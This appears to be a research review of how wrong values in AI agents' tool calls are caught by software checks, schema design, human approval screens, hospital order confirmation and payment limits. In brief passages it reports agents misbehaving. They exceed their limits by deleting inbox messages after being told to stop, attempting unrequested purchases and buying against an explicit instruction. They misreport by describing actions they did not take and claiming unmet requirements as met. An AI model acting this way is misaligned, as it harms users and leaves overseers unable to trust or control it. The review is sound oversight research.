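Agents seem to have assumed that a question about a number had to be answered with a number. With an earlier version of the warning, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Adding permission to give no count made the warning useful, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number kept wrong answers to at most 4% for every model.

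An LLM judge that could block results left 70.8% of answers wrong when it saw only the request and the response, and 6.1% when it also saw the results of the extra searches.

Three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs without protection and in 0.5% with the number withheld. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the models answered only 20.4% of fault-free questions correctly, down from 92.1%. They answered 98.1% of those questions correctly when the software ran the check.

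Withholding a number rarely leads to the correct one. Per 100 faulty runs, it avoided about 72 wrong answers and lost 14 correct ones, so it is worthwhile unless the benefit of a correct answer is more than about five times the harm of a wrong one. Most of the lost answers came from a fault that disrupted the check's own searches but did not affect the requested count.

### Costs and missed errors

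The checks increased the time for a faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed. The LLM judge took 47.2 seconds. Stopping at the first failed test would reduce the extra searches on a faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3 without missing any more errors.

The arithmetic check cannot detect a fault that keeps the totals consistent. For example, if a search for "batch_1" also counts "batch_10", and the service applies the same loose matching to "not batch_1", the two counts still add up. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after finishing the checks. On these faults, the checks reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

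The arithmetic check also cannot detect when the agent has searched for the wrong thing. Dip and colleagues reran the final searches behind 60 wrong answers from real services and found that the check would have caught 8. In 14 cases the agent had left out a condition, and in 38 it had written a different but internally consistent search.

These checks apply only to lookups, which is the largest gap for agents that take actions. Of 84 operations documented by 13 of the services, 61 allowed an exact check, but none of the five that change data did. Dip and colleagues suggest reading a record back after changing it, but they did not test this. Checking lookups before an action still matters because a wrong value can spread through the rest of the run, as Gurram found.

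Sending every call twice is a poor substitute. It helps when a fault disappears by the second attempt, but a service that ignores a filter once will usually ignore it again. In a test with bookings and payments, sending calls twice also caused an average of 2.36 repeated actions per run.

### Agents that notice an error and still fail

A service can also return a wrong value in reply to a correct request. *RITE* tested this with recorded workflows from online shopping, such as recommending products during a live video stream. It replayed each workflow up to one of 167 points and gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit error. The agent then continued freely, and after a wrong value or an error it could get the correct value by calling the tool again.

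Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success fell from 72–83% with the correct value to 28–40% with the wrong one. With an explicit error instead, success was 51–56%, so some of the loss comes from having to find the value again. Agents noticed the wrong value and acted on their suspicion in only 21–34% of runs.

In one run, a user had read an article about shares, but it was now filed under "Pet" and "Cat" in the record. The agent, GLM-5.2, found comedy and daily-life videos in the user's video history. It took the lack of financial videos as evidence that the user was interested in pets, and recommended search terms for cat food and litter.

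When an agent had noticed a problem, 65.5% of runs succeeded if it called the tool again and 38.7% if it did not, so repeating the call did not guarantee success. One agent retrieved the correct time window for a video stream, then replaced it with a ten-minute window of its own and picked the wrong comment.

The study tested a remedy called State Checker, which tells the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider verifying it before using it. On 81 of the points, all three models tested noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 repeated calls more than three times as often. Final success rose only modestly, and Opus 4.8 did not improve.

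An LLM judge scored these runs. In a sample of 100, it rated 69 as successful, while a majority of human reviewers rated 89 as successful. Actual success rates are therefore probably higher than its scores indicate, although the same judge scored all three conditions.

### Allowed values and unknown parameters

Changing the tool has produced larger gains than asking agents to be careful. The department field in the failed searches for security staff was described as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which gives one of 18 accepted terms. When the right term was not obvious, the models failed on all 88 attempts. After Li and colleagues listed all the accepted terms in the schema, the models failed on none of 89.

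Most of that improvement probably came from telling the models what the values were. Only 9 of 178 attempts failed for two other fields, whose descriptions already listed the values in prose. Putting the list in the schema also lets a validator reject values outside it, which models wrote in 3 of 395 calls. Capitalization can matter too. One service accepted "valid" but returned nothing for "VALID", and *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small model writing "USD" where the tool used "usd".

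Zero failures in this test shows only that the service recognised the value, and the search may still have returned the wrong people. The accepted departments that Li and colleagues found include "it", "product" and "research" but not engineering, so a model asked to find engineers has to choose a related term.

An incomplete list of accepted values can cause a similar error. A car-sales service described its condition field as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible cars of the wrong kind. Comparing search results would not expose this error, because the service executed the call correctly. With the complete list in the schema, such substitutions fell from 23 of 179 attempts to none of 176.

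Rejecting unknown parameter names also greatly reduced wrong answers. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real services in which one filter name was slightly wrong. Without protection, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. When the software rejected any parameter outside the published list, 21.0% were wrong and 70.8% were correct. The full set of checks did no better than this one alone. Most of the gain came from agents correcting their calls after learning the permitted names.

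This worked less well where the filter goes inside a free-text search string, which a list of parameter names does not cover. With all the checks active, 57% of answers were still wrong for the gene database run by NCBI, an American biotechnology centre, while none were wrong for ChEMBL.

The wording of the error message probably matters too. Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and its permitted values in all 113 of its rejections, while vendors said only that the input was invalid in each of their 14. Li and colleagues argue that an agent can use the first kind of message to repair its call but can only guess from the second. They give no repair rates.

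They also recommend showing agents fewer parameters. Given all 20 fields of one service, two of the models filled in a value they could not have known, such as a page marker, in every call. Restricting the tool to the three relevant fields stopped this.

### Units in the argument's name

There is much less evidence for putting units in parameter names. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, an essay from July 2026, recommends replacing `amount` with `amount_cents`, `timeout` with `timeout_ms` and `weight` with `weight_kg`. The argument is that a model may have read "amounts are in cents" thousands of words earlier, but it has to write `amount_cents` immediately before the number. This is plausible, and using such names in a new tool takes almost no work, but the essay reports no test of how many errors they prevent.

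*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) includes two calls in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, entered a wrong value even though the tool's description was correct. In the first, a user asked for "a five pound bag of rice", and the tool defined `quantity` as the number of each item, but the model entered 5 instead of 1. In the second, the tool numbered centuries so that 18 meant the 1700s, but the model entered 16 instead of 17 for the 17th century. A name such as `item_count` might have prevented the first mistake, but nobody tested it on this example.

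The essay recommends giving amounts of money as a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, together with a currency code, so that the receiving software can apply the right rule for each currency. An agent could still confuse dollars with cents, so the essay also recommends comparing the amount with other records. A refund should not exceed the original charge, and an amount almost exactly 100 times the usual one should be checked for a unit error.

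Such a check also needs testing. The essay's sample error message flags a refund of 4,200 cents because the customer asked for $42, even though the two amounts are equal.

### Dates and time zones

A fixed date format removes some ambiguity. An agent and a service can read 03/04/2026 as different days, but 2026-04-03 has one standard meaning. Times also need a zone or an offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In New York, 1:30 a.m. on 1 November 2026 occurred twice because the clocks went back. An offset of −04:00 or −05:00 distinguishes the two times.

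A time in the right format can still be wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on calendar problems such as adding one minute to 1:59 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward, which gives 3:00 a.m. It compared a minimal prompt with one that stated the required format and the rules for civil time. The table shows how the results differed between the two prompts on 500 realistic questions.

| Model | Answers in a valid format | Correct answers |
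|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 54% → 100% | 28% → 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% → 100% | 12% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% → 99% | 58% → 63% |
| GPT-5-nano | 96% → 95% | 73% → 73% |

With the longer prompt, more than half of Phi-4's answers were well-formed but wrong. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the share of its answers that were valid rose from 75% to 98%, while the share that were correct fell from 41% to 36%. These models are small or old and had no tools, so the figures do not measure how often a current agent books the wrong time.

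The benchmark's answers for the computer-generated questions come from an ordinary time-zone library. A tool could accept a local time, a named zone and a duration, and use the same kind of library to do the arithmetic. The agent would still have to supply the right starting values.

A web service can also ignore a date in the wrong format without returning an error. iNaturalist ignores dates written as DD/MM/YYYY and returns the unfiltered count. When Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with that format, 97.1% of answers were wrong. Checking parameter names did not help, because the name was valid. The full set of checks reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In the remaining cases, the agent gave no count. When the documentation had the correct format, agents without any checks answered correctly 88.6% of the time.

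## How well people catch wrong values before they approve them

A person who reads a request before it is sent may be able to stop a wrong value that the service would accept without an error. That person can know things no schema contains, such as which of two similarly named suppliers sent the invoice. But in tests with known errors, reviewers missed a large share of them.

### Reviewers who missed most of the errors

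Biro and colleagues ran a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of their 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. A draft counted as missed if the physician sent it with the error still in it, even if they had edited something else. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

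Programmers often miss an agent's errors even though they can run its code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a fault remained, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

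One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Across the 71 tasks with hidden faults, participants nearly always did some checking of their own, but they produced evidence of the fault in only 35, and in 5 of those they misread it.

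A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The share of faults fixed also rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results on the first three tasks. Practice may explain part of the rise, but telling reviewers which errors they missed seems worth trying.

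A guessed value can be hard to spot because it looks like one the agent found. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use a browsing agent to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

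The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In a test with 12 other people, the share of correct judgments rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The display relied on the agent's own account, so it gave a green check mark to any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met.

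### What the reviewer needs to see

If the agent writes the description in an approval request, that description may not match what the agent does. In a small study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one travel task, the agent listed a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

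Showing the actual call avoids this, but the call may mean little to the reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. One request showed the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The 36-character account ID in the bookkeeper's payment is just as hard to judge, even though it is exact.

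*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much additional information helps. The study divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each person judged six acceptable requests and six that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name, then asks to send that file to the auditor.

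| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Exact arguments are of limited use to a reviewer who cannot see what they should match. Gurram's annotators had a similar problem because they judged answers without seeing the correct tool replies. The benefit of linking the steps is less certain. After adjustment, linking them reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

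The bad requests came from agents misled by malicious text, rather than from accidental errors. The cases most like an ordinary wrong argument are those where the problem is visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Participants approved 10 of 40 such requests with the log and 7 of 40 with the linked steps. Both versions showed the instructions on the screen, so being able to compare a request directly with its source does not guarantee that people notice a mismatch.

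### Approving actions that nobody requested

People can also approve a request that they understand but that goes beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the tasks required and 7 that nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

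One group decided whether to approve each action, taking about 8 seconds per action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. The 40% is partly due to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of unrequested actions.

Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Their rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but more unrequested actions went ahead than in the first group, and the saving in total time was too small to be reliable. The cause of the higher approval rate is unclear because the designs differed in several ways and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the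 group with rules.

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

Suppose an operator reports that users approve 91% of an agent's requests. The users may be careless, or the agent may seldom make mistakes. The approval rate *A* depends on the share of requests that are bad (*p*), the share of bad requests that users approve (*m*, the miss rate) and the share of good requests that they approve (*g*):

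*A* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*g*

With the short description in Hossain and colleagues' test, users approved 55% of bad requests (*m*) and 91.7% of good ones (*g*). If 1% of requests were bad, users would approve 91.3% of all requests. They would approve 90.8% if they caught every bad request and 91.8% if they caught none, so the overall approval rate would be nearly the same whatever the miss rate.

Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Many of Yan's participants may have been glad that the assistant offered to call the airport. A refusal also does not prove that the user found an error. With the linked steps, participants refused 14.2% of good requests. If 1% of requests were bad and people behaved the same way, about 95% of their refusals would block good requests.

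People would probably behave differently if bad requests were that rare. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the user had switched on automatic approval, and some users said they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. A log would show the automatically approved actions as approved even though nobody read them.

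An operator could measure how often reviewers miss wrong values by planting known errors among the requests or by checking a random sample of approved actions against their sources.

### When agents ask

An agent can ask the user too often, too seldom or about the wrong choice. In the tests in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose among several valid options without consulting the participants, which frustrated them. A person who sees only the final order may not know there was another option. Participants in the tests who supervised an agent paid less attention to the parts of the page it did not use.

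Telling an agent to ask first is not a reliable safeguard either. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her order to stop. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* sometimes failed to ask even when the user had requested a review first. It is safer to have the tool block unapproved calls.

People can make the wrong decision even when they are asked about the right actions. In a third version of Yan's test, the model Claude Sonnet 5 decided which of the 18 actions needed approval. It sent 10 to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time.

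*When Should Users Check?* presents a method for choosing when to ask the user to check an agent's work. Checking every step takes time, but if the user checks only at the end and finds a failure, they must search the whole run for the error and repeat part of it. The method works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected time. In one example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

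The calculation assumes that the user recognises an error at each checkpoint. In the preliminary study behind it, users failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, which is often impossible after a payment. For irreversible actions, the checkpoint has to come before the action, even if a later check would save time.

### The wrong-patient trial

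Hospitals have tested confirmation on a much larger scale. A clinician can place a valid order in the wrong patient's record, and the software will accept it. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, compared two ways of preventing this in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what each group had to do:

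- **Click to confirm:** the screen showed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicked once to continue.
- **Re-enter:** the clinician had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.
- **Control:** the clinician did neither.

Most wrong-patient orders leave no label in the record, so the researchers counted a pattern called retract-and-reorder. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, give the steps:

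1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

To test the measure, Adelman and colleagues examined 223 of these events and confirmed 170 (76.2%) as wrong-patient orders. In the trial, clicking reduced the odds of an event by 16% compared with the control group (95% interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (95% interval 29% to 50%).

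The effect on real errors may have been larger. Suppose that 23.8% of events in the control group were false alarms and that neither intervention changed their number. The odds ratio of 0.60 is close to a ratio of rates because the events are rare. The number of real errors would then fall to (0.60 − 0.238) / 0.762 = 0.48 of its original level, a reduction of about 52%. The same calculation gives a reduction of 21% for clicking.

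However, the measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it misses orders that stayed in the wrong record. If re-entry changed how often clinicians noticed a mistake afterwards, the count would change even if the number of mistakes did not. The trial therefore does not directly measure how many wrong orders reached patients.

### Later studies of wrong-patient orders

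*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), a smaller study of re-entry, also reports an improvement, with 35% fewer near misses during an eight-week project. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

Part of the benefit of re-entry may come from the pause rather than the typing. In a study by Green and colleagues, clinicians could not close the confirmation message for 2.5 seconds, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30% in the short term. That drop is closer to the result for re-entry than for a simple click, but the hospitals and methods differed. A trial that compared re-entry with a pause of the same length would separate the two effects.

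Patient photographs may help clinicians avoid wrong-patient errors without slowing them down. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2,558,746 orders, found fewer of these errors when the record showed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system when the patient had a photograph. Neither study randomised the photographs, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways from those without.

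American safety guidance used to recommend that clinicians open only one patient record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the advice was removed after a randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in errors. Some clinicians had avoided the limit by using a colleague's login or giving verbal orders.

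### Re-entering a value from its source

A payment system could use re-entry in a similar way. The agent prepares a $200 payment, and the software shows the bookkeeper an empty amount field instead of the agent's figure. She types the amount from the invoice. If the two figures differ, the software blocks the payment and shows both.

This forces a comparison only if she takes the amount from the invoice. If the agent's figure is on the screen, she can copy it and approve the agent's mistake. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in automated judges. Weatherford and colleagues describe hospital staff who satisfy a barcode check without making the comparison, by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband away from the bedside.

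Re-entry suits short values with a clear source, such as an amount, a date or a patient's date of birth. A 36-character account ID is too long to expect anyone to type, so the software could look up the account holder's name for the bookkeeper to compare with the name on the invoice. Calculated values are harder to re-enter because there may be no document to copy them from. For the $40,000 credit facility in Bank-World, a reviewer would have to work out independently that $7,686.22 remained. Re-entry also would not have stopped the refund to the wrong card in the tablet case, because the customer wanted the refund on that card.

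Checking one field does not protect the others. Typing a patient's initials, for example, would do little to catch a wrong dose. In one year at the health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled 20,153 medication orders and replaced them with orders for a different dose, and they replaced 5,764 with orders for a different patient. Not all of the original orders were errors.

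Re-entry takes only seconds per order, but the time adds up. It took 6.6 seconds in Adelman and colleagues' trial. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports an average of 6.2 seconds, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 orders would go to the wrong patient and that re-entry prevents 40% of those errors. It would then prevent one error per 2,500 orders, which at 6.6 seconds each would take about 4.6 hours of clinicians' time. That could be worthwhile for potassium orders but not for $20 refunds, so a company could require re-entry only above a certain amount or for a new payee.

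None of the agent studies above compared having users re-enter values with having them click to approve. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) came close, with software that let users either press "Proceed" or choose an action and fill in its values themselves, for tasks such as a $12,000 credit card payment. But users who suspected nothing could press "Proceed" without typing any values.

The hospital results may not carry over to agents. A clinician who enters the patient's details is checking their own choice and usually knows whom they meant to treat, whereas someone supervising an agent is checking the agent's choice and may have to open another document to find the right value. Re-entry could catch more errors here because it makes people look up the value, or fewer because they resent the work and copy whatever figure is easiest to find. A useful trial would plant a few wrong amounts, dates and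 payees among ordinary requests and measure misses, false refusals and time with each method.

Hospitals that let agents place orders would also need another way to count errors. Spector and colleagues' search excludes computer-generated orders, and it finds only mistakes that the person who made them notices and corrects within minutes. If an agent never noticed its mistake, the log would show no such correction.

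## Limits, payee checks and signed instructions in finance

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and instead created an order for $444 billion. No AI agent was involved, but the case is the best-documented example of how limits and warnings handle a wrong value. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how each safeguard performed.

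### A number in the wrong field

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares that followed an index. The order screen offered two ways to set the size, a "Notional" field for the value in dollars and a "Quantity" field for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity", which was a valid entry because both fields take a number. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the order was about 7,700 times too large.

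The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at only one field, which normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. A blank field or an error message would have been safer than a substitute price.

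### What the hard limits stopped

Citigroup's software had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which a trader could override after seeing a warning. The table follows the order through the bank's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures, which do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
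| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000, so the dollar limit was about 12,000 times that average. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, still under the dollar limit.

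Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. A rule against orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled it. The London desk applied that rule to orders it sent straight to an exchange, but not to orders that went through the algorithm.

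A $4 billion limit stops only enormous mistakes. If the trader had typed one zero too many in the correct field, the order would have been for $580 million and only a soft limit would have applied. A company can set much tighter hard limits for an agent that does one kind of job, especially if the company knows the right amount for each payment, as with the authorised instalments in Bank-World.

The algorithm also reduced the damage by spreading the sale over the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, sent its tokens in a single irreversible transfer.

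### 711 warnings in one window

The order set off 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard limits, and the software listed them all in a pop-up window that showed only 18 lines at a time. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. The basket's total value had also exceeded a soft limit of $100 million, but without the price feed that warning showed only that the total could not be found.

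A second window then showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The window was short and its total was more than 3,000 times too high, but the trader clicked "OK", so a shorter list of warnings probably would not have been enough.

The people who were supposed to monitor trading did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team did not email a colleague until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

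The trader found the mistake at 09:07 by opening a separate risk report. It should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. This state check worked because the trader knew roughly what the result should be. The sale coincided with a brief fall of about 4% in a European share index, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Afterwards the bank added the $4 billion basket limit and the 95% volume limit in London, and cut the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a share after a large price move. Staff had raised the price move needed to trigger it from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed the setting since. The PRA criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through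 all of them.

An agent could read all 711 warnings but might not act on them. Dip and colleagues found that withholding a bad number worked far better than warning about it. This supports hard limits in payment tools, set where the agent cannot change or override them.

### $280 becomes $81 trillion

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, trace the error to a rarely used back-up screen. A sanctions filter had stopped four payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck, so technical staff told an employee to enter them by hand. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

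A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error and approved it for processing the next morning. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that, according to the bank, a payment of that size could not have gone out and other controls would have stopped it.

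That is probably true of $81 trillion, but less reassuring about smaller errors. If the employee had credited $2,800 instead of $280, the balances might not have looked odd. Gandel and Franklin also report that Citigroup had ten incidents in 2024, and 13 in 2023, in which it processed a wrong amount of at least $1 billion and recovered the money. In 2020, the bank sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to send $7.8 million in interest. That money did leave the bank, and a two-year legal battle followed.

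### Payee name checks

Limits on payment size don't catch an ordinary amount sent to the wrong account. British banks check for this error with a service called Confirmation of Payee, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one, Verification of Payee. The payer enters a name along with the account details. Before the money moves, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name belongs to that account, and the payer sees a match, a close match or no match. The payer can generally go ahead anyway, so the check is a soft limit unless the payer's own software blocks the payment after a mismatch.

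In the earlier example, two suppliers have account numbers ending in 0417 and 0471. If the agent takes the name from the invoice but copies the other supplier's number, the receiving bank finds a different name on the account and reports no match. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record and copies both the name and the number, they match and the payment passes. The check is therefore much more useful if the name comes from the invoice or the bookkeeper rather than from the record that supplied the number. Even then, it does not catch a payment sent to the wrong one of a supplier's two accounts.

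A payee check also cannot catch a wrong amount. The query contains a name and an account but no amount, so the answer is the same for $200 and $20,000. Adding the amount would not help, because the receiving bank knows who owns the account but not what the payer owes.

The European rules let businesses switch off the check when they submit many payments together. A company whose agent prepares payroll or supplier batches has a good reason to leave it on, since a person would find it hard to spot one wrong account among hundreds.

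### What the user signs in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* attaches two digitally signed records, called mandates, to each purchase. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies receive a payment mandate covering the money. The signatures let each recipient detect changes made to a mandate after it was signed.

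If the user is present, they see the final cart and sign both mandates. If the user will be away, the process is longer:

1. The agent drafts both mandates with limits, such as the permitted shop, the items and a maximum price.
2. A screen that does not use a language model shows the draft to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents.
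4. The agent signs final mandates for that cart and sends them with the ones the user approved.
5. The merchant checks the shop and the items against the user's limits. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the amount and the payee before releasing those details.

Ordinary code must do the checks in the last step, even if a merchant or payment company uses a language model elsewhere. The merchant normally does not see the user's maximum price, because it is in the payment mandate. The merchant therefore cannot check the amount against that limit, but it also does not learn how much more the user was willing to pay.

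### Which wrong values get through

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user approves one pair of limited-edition sneakers, size 9, from one shop, for at most $200. The agent buys them for $199. The table applies the protocol's rules to some mistakes the agent could make instead.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $299 | Blocked by the amount limit |
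| It orders two pairs | Blocked by the item check |
| It tries to pay another shop | Blocked by the list of payees |
| It pays $199 because it overlooked a discount to $150 | Allowed |
| It drafts the mandate for size 9 when the user asked for size 8, and the user approves | Allowed |
| It drafts a limit of $2,000, and the user approves | Purchases up to $2,000 allowed |

The last two mistakes occur before the user signs, so it is up to the user to notice them on the approval screen. Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve bad requests even when the screen shows the instructions to compare them with.

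The protocol allows a signed limit to include a minimum as well as a maximum, so a user with a $200 bill could set both to $200, and the payment company would refuse any other amount. This works only if the user knows the right sum in advance. A limit of $40,000, the size of the credit facility in Bank-World, would have allowed the agents' mistaken payments of $19,000.

The limits can also contain unit errors. According to the documentation, the maximum and minimum amounts are whole numbers of cents, but the sample entry beside that rule has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. A separate limit on total spending over several purchases accepts any number, and its definition gives no unit, only the example 1000.00. If an agent enters a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, and the payment company reads the figure as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000. The opposite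 error would turn $1,000 into $10, but the user would soon notice because it would block ordinary purchases.

The specification partly protects against duplicate payments, a common error among the weaker models in the data-purchasing test. When a user sets a total budget, the payment company must add up the earlier payments and refuse any new one that would exceed the budget, but a second payment for the same item could still fit within it. For single purchases, the specification tells the agent not to present another signed limit until it has received a rejection of the previous one. An agent that wrongly believes its payment failed might not follow that rule.

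### Prevention, evidence and refunds

AP2's developers present signed proof of the user's intent as "directly addressing the risk of agent error or hallucination". For disputes, however, the specification describes only how the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, and it leaves the resolution procedure to others.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by Aashis Luitel, is more critical of the protocol, which its headline calls "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to that instruction.

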